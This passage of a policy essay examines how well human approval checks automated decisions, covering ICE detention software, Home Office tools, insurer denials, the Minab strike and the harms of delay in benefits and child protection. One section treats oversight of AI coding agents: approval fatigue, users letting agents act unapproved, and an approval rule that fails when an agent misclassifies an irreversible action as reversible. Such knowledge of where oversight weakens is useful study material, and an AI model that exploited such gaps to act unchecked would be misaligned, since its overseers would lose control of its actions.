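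The paper's examples show how officials can have formal power but be unable to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many staff who were supposed to check debt notices, and could have stopped wrong ones, processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

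### Officers who overrode advice to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a questionnaire and scoring program to advise officers whether to detain someone. According to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an officer asks the person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, before accepting or overriding the program's recommendation.

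In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) examined 1.4 million of these assessments from 2012 to 2016. Officers and supervisors had to enter an explanation only when they disagreed with the program, so agreeing was less work.

The extra work did not stop officers from disagreeing when the program was lenient. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Officers had to explain overrides in either direction, so that requirement cannot account for the difference. Blame is a more likely cause, since an officer may be held responsible if someone they release commits a crime, but will probably never learn that someone they detained was harmless. Hausman also suggests that the officers' lack of independence matters, since they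 answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not.

Disagreement also changed for reasons that had little to do with the people detained. Koulish and Calvo report that it rose from about 4% of cases to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The administration also kept editing the program so that staff would disagree less. Officers overrode nearly 22% of its recommendations in the first year and 7.6% after changes in 2014, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. The override rate fell partly because the software had moved towards what the officers already wanted, so the decline is not good evidence that the software became more accurate.

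On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the program's possible recommendations. The program could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and it referred cases two-thirds less often than before. It soon recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change, when the people arrested should have been similar. The share released, outright or on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and when they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

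For every 100 people assessed, about five were detained because ICE had changed its software, although an official approved every detention. The change should have made little difference if the officers had been judging each person for themselves. Hausman can't separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effects of other scoring changes made the same day. The study also doesn't show which policy was right, because it doesn't measure how many of those five would have fled or hurt someone. It is still strong evidence that approval was a weak check on what the software recommended.

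More recent records suggest that little has changed. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that government inspectors found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released only about 3% of the 339,478 people the program had recommended detaining. Staff had not sufficiently justified 71% of the 266 releases sampled. The sample did not include people whom officers detained on the program's advice, so it cannot show whether officers justified those detentions any better.

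### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends enforcement steps against people without immigration status, including preparing their removal and cutting off services and benefits. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, draws on training materials that the campaign group obtained through information requests. It reports that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. For several kinds of case, including removals, they also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

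The second rule is badly suited to irreversible harm. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a removal may need every available day to change her mind before someone acts on it, whereas the Home Office can usually propose a wrongly rejected removal again the next month.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC provides only recommendations, that staff consider each one, and that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The rule that staff give reasons for rejections worked poorly even as a way to show developers where the tool goes wrong. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's own evaluation found that staff chose the catch-all reason "not listed" disproportionately often. The evaluation also found a higher acceptance rate than under earlier systems, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that staff were checking them less carefully.

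Staff who check carefully may still confirm a mistake. The training materials tell them to consult other Home Office databases, but Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* notes that official records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If the database they consult contains the same wrong status as the data behind the recommendation, the check will make a mistaken recommendation look sound.

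A second Home Office tool advised on whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. It could recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking. In the summer of 2023, while staff were using the tool for every quarterly review, they ended tracking in 0.9% of cases. The training materials suggest that a checker could send back a decision to remove an ankle tag, but could only give the caseworker feedback on a decision to keep one. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it saved work.

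Officials might have kept nearly everyone on tracking anyway, so the low rate does not prove that the tool caused the outcome. But neither the tag tool nor the American program after 2017 offered the most lenient outcome, so the official had to think of it herself. An agency that wants a real check should show that outcome on the same screen as the others. It could also ask the official for a short reason whichever way she decides, at least when accepting the recommendation would deprive someone of their liberty.

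### Approving in bulk

Some approvals take too little time for anyone to have read the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. If so, the harm was mostly a bill that the company could later pay. But a 1.2-second approval would not protect patients if the same method decided who could have surgery.

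People who supervise AI agents also face many approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them, which the company calls "approval fatigue". The 93% figure alone could mean only that most requests are reasonable.

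Many users eventually stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable when they can restore an earlier version of a file, but an interruption comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent.

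The company also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public service. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would therefore produce about one request for every 125 actions, which might be few enough for a person to read each request properly.

These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the actions, and Anthropic could not always see what happened before or after them. Programming made up nearly half of the actions, and mistakes in code are often easy to undo. The classification is based on whether an action can be undone rather than how much harm it does, so an unimportant email counts, while a reversible change that exposes patients' records for an hour might not. The rule would also fail whenever the software misjudged an irreversible action as reversible,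 because nobody would be asked to approve it.

### Approving a strike

A review after a military strike cannot help anyone the strike killed, so any check has to come before it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive covers weapons, but much military AI is software that recommends targets to people. For that software, the main safeguards are the commander's decision and the duty under the laws of war to take feasible steps to verify a target.

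On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

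The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the unreleased review reportedly named cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Chennamkulath writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That is compatible with the other accounts if the software correctly processed an outdated record.

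A person probably approved the Minab strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but this was his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

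Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The pace of the strikes is not enough to work out how much time they have. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war.

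If these reports are right, Minab shows that a person can approve a strike without anyone noticing a school. It also suggests that approvers can miss an error because they look at the same old record as the software and see no conflicting information. But one strike cannot show how often approval fails, because nobody outside the military knows how many mistaken targets reviewers removed that day. The strike might also have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

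Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides. Such checks come too late for the people killed, but without them a military cannot learn how many mistakes its approvers miss. It could also count the strikes that approvers refused and find out what the targeted buildings were, which would show more about the value of approval than a single disaster can.

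### Helping approvers to refuse

Approvers need enough time to look for a reason to refuse. EDPS cites a 2017 study of aviation and similar work, which found that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's answer and that time pressure can make this worse. Approvers are therefore likely to miss more mistakes if their time limit is set to match the software's speed. An agency could instead measure how long experienced staff take to find known mistakes in old files, and allow approvers at least that long for pending files.

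More time helps an approver little without independent information. A recent photograph of the building in Minab might have helped more than another hour with the old record, and a phone call to Mr X might have revealed his illness. Before an irreversible action, the approver should have to consult at least one source the software did not use. She could also record her own view before she sees the recommendation.

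The approver needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it. ICE officers were formally allowed to release people, but to do so they had to contradict the program, write an explanation and risk having a supervisor reverse the decision. If inspectors reviewed equal numbers of acceptances and refusals, a careless acceptance would carry some risk too. The inspectors should come from outside the approver's chain of command, because a manager with a target to meet may treat every refusal as a delay.

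Finally, the caseload has to fit the number of staff. An official who needs 20 minutes for a file can read 21 in a seven-hour day. If software proposes 200 benefit terminations a day, the office needs ten such officials. Three officials could read 63 files properly or sign all 200 after about six minutes each. The office would do better to require prior approval only for cases where people are most likely to lose their homes, and review a sample of the others afterwards. If there are more than 63 such high-risk cases a day, some of those terminations will have to wait.

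## Harm caused by delay and inaction

The strongest argument against a general rule of prior approval is that delay can harm people who are waiting for help. They may die, go bankrupt or stay in a violent home before anyone reviews their case, and a correct decision later cannot undo that harm.

### Waiting for disability benefits

Examiners and judges decide disability claims at the US Social Security Administration. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked appeals of refused claims against death and bankruptcy records in *Social Security Disability* (2020). Of the people who appealed between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 (about 1.2%) died before a final decision. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 (1.3%) filed for bankruptcy while they waited. Nextgov's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024) counts deaths at all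 stages of a claim, in a year when an average of more than 1.6 million people were waiting.

These figures do not measure how many deaths or bankruptcies the wait caused, and GAO did not try to find out. Applicants for disability benefits are often very ill, and those awaiting a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population. They died at a quarter of the rate of people recently awarded benefits, because examiners approve many of the sickest applicants early. The annual death rate among people with pending appeals rose from 0.52% to 0.72% between 2011 and 2018, but GAO did not adjust these rates for age. SSA's actuaries adjusted for age and sex and found a slight decline among people awaiting a hearing in the years they studied.

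The deaths are better evidence of how many people a correction comes too late to help. About 49% of completed appeals succeeded. If the people who died waiting had equally strong cases, about 54,000 of them were entitled to benefits but died before they could be awarded them. Their families can sometimes collect the back payments. The Social Security Administration eventually approved 45% of those who filed for bankruptcy while waiting, but any back payment came too late to prevent the bankruptcy.

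A 2015 study by the economists David Autor, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand measured how waiting for a decision on disability benefits affects applicants' later work and earnings. Social Security Administration offices assign applicants to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners work faster than others, which allowed the economists to isolate the effect of delay. An extra 2.1 months before the first decision reduced the share of applicants who later did substantial paid work by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%, and cut their average annual earnings by $178, about 5%. The losses lasted for years. Applicants must largely stay out of work while they wait, since earning more than a set limit ($1,260 a month for most people in 2020) can disqualify them, and returning becomes harder the longer they are away.

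The effect on each person is small, but people whom examiners refused spent an average of more than 15 further months appealing. If the damage grew in proportion to the wait, which the study did not establish, those months would reduce the share of these people doing substantial work by about 2.6 percentage points.

### Waiting for treatment

Doctors often blame prior authorisation for harm to their patients. In an AMA survey of 1,000 American physicians, 95% said it delays necessary care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event such as hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 20% said it had led to a hospitalisation. The AMA represents doctors and campaigns for changes to prior authorisation, so its members have a stake in the answers. The survey also counts doctors rather than patients. The 1,000 doctors would make about two million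 requests a year at the 40 a week each that they reported, and 260 doctors recalled at least one serious event at some point, which is too little information to estimate the risk per request.

Better-designed studies find that authorisation requirements have large effects on treatment, but the effects on health are less clear. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used the random assignment of many low-income people to drug plans under Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. Requiring authorisation for a drug cut its use by 26.9%. About half of the people deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. The requirements saved $96 per person a year in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork. The estimated health effects were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a significant improvement.

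Whether a wait does lasting damage depends heavily on the illness. *Waiting times for health services, health, and labour market outcomes* reviews 20 studies of waits for care rather than for approval. One English study found that long waits left hip and knee replacement patients with a worse quality of life, but found no such effect for patients with varicose veins or hernias. Another found no link between waiting times and deaths in hospital after coronary bypass surgery.

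A new approval requirement can cause long delays. Traditional Medicare had mostly avoided prior authorisation until January 2026, when a pilot began requiring it in six states for 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours travelling for one injection because nobody told him before his first trip that he needed approval. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

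*Snapshot Report*, by Senator Cantwell, cites a hospital association survey in Washington state, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. A 78-year-old man with severe back pain could not drive or leave the house for much of the seven weeks it took to get approval for an injection, which the company had at first refused. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the survey covered only 16 hospitals. But government records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit also show that companies often missed the 72-hour target for a reply, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days.

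### Reading time and queueing time

The clinicians who reviewed denials probably caused little of that delay. A month before the launch, one company warned Medicare that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Another company's website showed a request's progress only to the employee who had submitted it, so the request could stall when that employee was off work. These faults would have delayed patients even if software had made every decision alone.

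In other programmes, most of the time goes on waiting for a person to become free. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one official and files arriving at random, the average wait before she opens a file is

time per file × load ÷ (1 − load),

where the load is the share of her working time that the files take up. If each file takes 20 minutes and the load is 80%, a file waits 80 minutes on average. At 95% it waits more than six hours, and if files arrive faster than she can read them, the queue keeps growing.

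In disability claims, the wait depends heavily on the queue, which an agency can shorten a lot while still having people decide. According to NOSSCR (2024), an association of claimants' representatives, the average first decision took about 110 days from 2013 to 2018 and 217 days in 2023, although people made the decisions throughout. GAO found that the median wait for a hearing before a judge rose from 396 days for requests made in 2011 to 687 days for those made in 2016. The wait for a second examiner's review hardly changed. SSA (2025) reported that first decisions were down to 209 days. By early 2026 the average hearing case took 265 days, the shortest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

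The approval requirement is still partly responsible for harm caused by a backlog. If a legislature requires an official to approve every case but does not fund enough officials, a queue is a predictable result of the requirement, so the harm it causes should be included in *d*, the harm from delay in the inequality.

Much of the harm from prior authorisation happens before a reviewer receives the request. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers typically decided a standard request in about a day. Yet in a 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a medicine or care they needed in the previous two years. A median can hide very long waits, and the insurers' figures exclude prescription drugs. The figures also count time only from when the doctor submits the request, so they leave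 out the time spent collecting records.

Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, measured the effects of prior authorisation paperwork. Some Pennsylvania Medicaid plans require authorisation for attention deficit drugs only above or below a certain age. The researchers compared children on either side of the cutoff, using plans without a cutoff to account for other effects of age. Authorisation made children 14.7% less likely to take the drugs, but those who did get them waited only 2.4 days longer. Use also fell among children who met the plan's criteria and should have been approved. The researchers attribute most of the overall reduction to the hassle of applying, not to insurers rejecting unsuitable patients.

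Refusals are a large part of the problem for some cancer drugs, and reviewing requests faster would not help a patient whose plan excludes the drug. Insurers initially rejected most prescriptions for the 12,134 blood cancer patients in Myshko (2026). After 90 days, 15% of the Medicare patients and 37% of those with commercial insurance still had no approval.

### Reports that nobody investigated

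In November 2013 Arizona disclosed that child protection staff had set aside about 6,500 hotline reports since 2009 without the investigations that state law required. Officials had already found at least 125 cases in which someone later alleged that a child had been abused. Some of those allegations may have been false, but other children may have suffered abuse that nobody reported again.

A 2011 study by Emily Putnam-Hornstein followed children born in California between 1999 and 2006. Those who had been reported as maltreated, whether or not officials acted on the report, were 5.9 times as likely as otherwise similar children to die of an inflicted injury before age five. Reported children probably lived in more dangerous homes, so investigations might not have saved them. Stronger evidence that investigating helps comes from Allegheny, where children just above the cutoff for investigation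 by default suffered fewer injuries than those just below it.

If every investigation had to wait for approval, children in immediate danger would need an approver who could respond within hours, including at night. Arizona's child welfare staff were already setting reports aside to manage their workload.

### Losses that leave no record

A wrongfully evicted tenant has a court order and knows what to appeal against. But when a doctor prescribes a different drug because the authorisation form isn't worth the trouble, the insurer never refuses anything and the patient may not know there was another option. Most of the loss that Alpert and Sun measured is of this kind, and they could detect it only by comparing thousands of children's records.

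Even people who receive a refusal seldom challenge it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed only a small share of denials by these insurers, which run the private plans that many Medicare patients choose. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part. An insurer could therefore make many mistakes without hearing about most of them. The success rate does not show that four in five denials were wrong, because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor adds a missing document.

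Agencies rarely look for losses caused by delay. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the Social Security Administration had never before calculated how many people died in a year while waiting at any stage. An agency that relied on complaints to compare wrongful action with delay would find far more evidence of harm from wrongful action, because almost none of its complaints would be about delay. It could get a fairer comparison by recording how long each request waited and contacting a random sample of people who gave up.

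Child protection is partly an exception, because a child's death at home can become national news. In late 2008 the press reported on the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler whom social workers and doctors in London had seen many times, and councils' applications to take children into care then rose sharply across England. Child protection officials may fear blame for inaction more than for an unnecessary removal, whereas hardly anyone blames a benefits office for a slow decision.

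### Should harm by omission count for less?

Some people accept that delay does serious harm but would still give it less weight, because the state did not inflict it. The philosopher Philippa Foot defended this distinction between inflicting harm and allowing it with two rescue cases. In one, you are driving to save five people from drowning and have to leave a sixth to drown elsewhere. In the other, a man is trapped on the only road to the five, and you would have to drive over him. Most people think you may leave the sixth person but may not run over the trapped man, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

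Foot argues that the trapped man's right not to be killed is harder to override than the sixth person's claim to help. For the same reason, it is worse for a state to imprison an innocent man than to be slow to help a sick applicant. The distinction also protects people from officials. If failing to prevent a crime were as bad as committing an equally harmful wrong, the police could justify locking up many harmless people to stop one dangerous person.

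The best reply is that the state is seldom just a bystander. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that governments always have to choose between policies that each leave some people worse off, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by calling one of those policies inaction. Their argument is especially convincing where the state has closed off the alternatives. For example, it tells disability applicants that they may lose their claim if they earn too much, then makes them wait a year. It also forbids a worried neighbour to take a child away from violent parents, and tells her to call a hotline instead.

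Courts have disagreed about whether a state is responsible for harm it fails to prevent. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin officials received repeated reports that a man was beating his young son but left the boy with him. When the boy was four, his father beat him so badly that it caused permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits what a state may do to people but generally does not oblige it to protect them from private violence. In dissent, Justice Brennan argued that by directing all such reports to one department, Wisconsin had led everyone else to assume that the department would act. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to his view in *Z v United Kingdom* (2001), which found a violation of the children's rights after a council left four children in severe neglect for more than four years.

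Foot's distinction seems sound for strangers, but it gives an agency much less of an excuse once people have to depend on it. Anyone who keeps the distinction must still decide how much extra weight to give wrongful action. In the earlier eviction example where delay seriously harmed one person in twenty, requiring approval avoided 440 in harm and imposed a burden of 1,030. To justify requiring approval, someone would have to consider harm by action at least 2.3 times as bad as the same harm by omission.

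### Acting provisionally

An agency can often protect people while a decision is pending, so it does not have to choose between hasty action and harmful delay.

| Arrangement | Mistake it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments continue until a hearing | Stopping a benefit wrongly | Money for people who were not entitled to it |
| Interim payment to an applicant | Leaving an eligible person without income | The same, plus the work of choosing who gets it |
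| Emergency measure that lapses unless a person confirms it | Acting too late, and letting a wrongful action continue | Whatever the person loses before it lapses |
| Emergency child removal followed by a hearing | Leaving a child in danger | Days away from home for children who were safe |
| Request counts as granted after a deadline | Leaving a request unanswered | Grants that a reviewer would have refused |

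Congress later gave disability recipients the continued payments that the Supreme Court had refused George Eldridge. In the early 1980s, SSA reviewed existing recipients and ended benefits for nearly half a million people, about 200,000 of whom got their benefits back. People whose benefits SSA now ends on medical grounds can ask to keep receiving them until a judge decides their appeal. They normally have to ask within ten days of getting the notice, so the rule would not have protected someone like Mr X. If they lose, they may have to repay the money. The 200,000 reinstatements show that many people needed such protection, but there seems to be no good study of how many evictions or debts it has prevented.

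*Interim payments* help people who have not yet received anything. SSA can pay the poorest applicants for up to six months if their condition makes approval likely, and it does not reclaim the money if it later decides they are not disabled. British councils that cannot decide a private tenant's housing benefit claim within 14 days must usually make a payment on account. There is little evidence on how well these schemes work, and they can help only if someone notices that a case is urgent. SSA has a similar difficulty in providing faster disability hearings. GAO found that SSA identified about 425,000 of more than seven million appeals as critical between 2010 and 2020, and that some people who qualified for faster treatment may not have received it.

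Interim payments could also help while an official checks a proposed award. In 2023, SSA spent $68 million reviewing 323,000 disability awards before they took effect. The reviews reversed about 5,500 awards, and SSA expected about 3,100 of those reversals to survive appeal. It estimated that this would eventually save $824 million, or about $12 for every dollar spent. But more than 98% of the awards stood, and about 2,400 people would have to appeal to regain an award that had been reversed. Paying everyone during the review would reduce the savings but spare most applicants a gap in income.

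An *emergency measure that lapses* lets someone act at once, but the action expires after a short time. In England the police can keep a child in a safe place for up to 72 hours without a court order. A court can then make an emergency order for up to eight days and extend it once, by up to seven. Software could similarly freeze a suspicious payment until noon the next day, when the freeze would end unless an official had confirmed it. If a backlog delayed the official's review, the payment would be released rather than stay frozen. If some released payments turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would have a reason to hire more staff.

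The time limit protects people only if whoever confirms the measure is willing to end it. American states require a court hearing soon after an *emergency child removal*, often within about three days. The Marshall Project, a news organisation, found in 2020 that nearly 17,000 American children a year went home within ten days of their removal. Some may have needed only brief care, perhaps because a parent was in hospital, but others had probably been safe at home. A quick hearing can shorten such a separation, but it can't undo the fright of the first night. In Sweden, judges almost never end emergency care early, so it is doubtful that a hearing there shortens the separation.

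When a request counts as granted after a deadline passes, the decision-maker bears the risk of delay. Under a 2022 Michigan law, a prior authorisation request is granted if the insurer fails to answer in time. Before the Medicare pilot launched, the company with unfinished software planned a similar approach, approving every request until the software worked. It wrote to Medicare that "auto-affirming is the only path available". This would have protected patients from the company's delays, but Medicare would have paid for some of the care that the pilot was meant to prevent. By March, doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits for the same company's answers, so the plan evidently did not protect everyone.

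Deadlines can also make decisions worse. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines the US drug regulator approved shortly before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although the regulator disputed the data. If applications were approved automatically at the deadline, officials might refuse any they had not had time to read. Approving a gun licence or a risky drug by default would also be dangerous.

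Supplying a small amount of a medicine by default while approval is pending can avoid much of the danger of delay. When a Medicaid plan requires authorisation for a drug, federal law gives it 24 hours to respond and provides for at least a 72-hour supply in an emergency. If the plan later refuses authorisation, it loses only the cost of that short supply.
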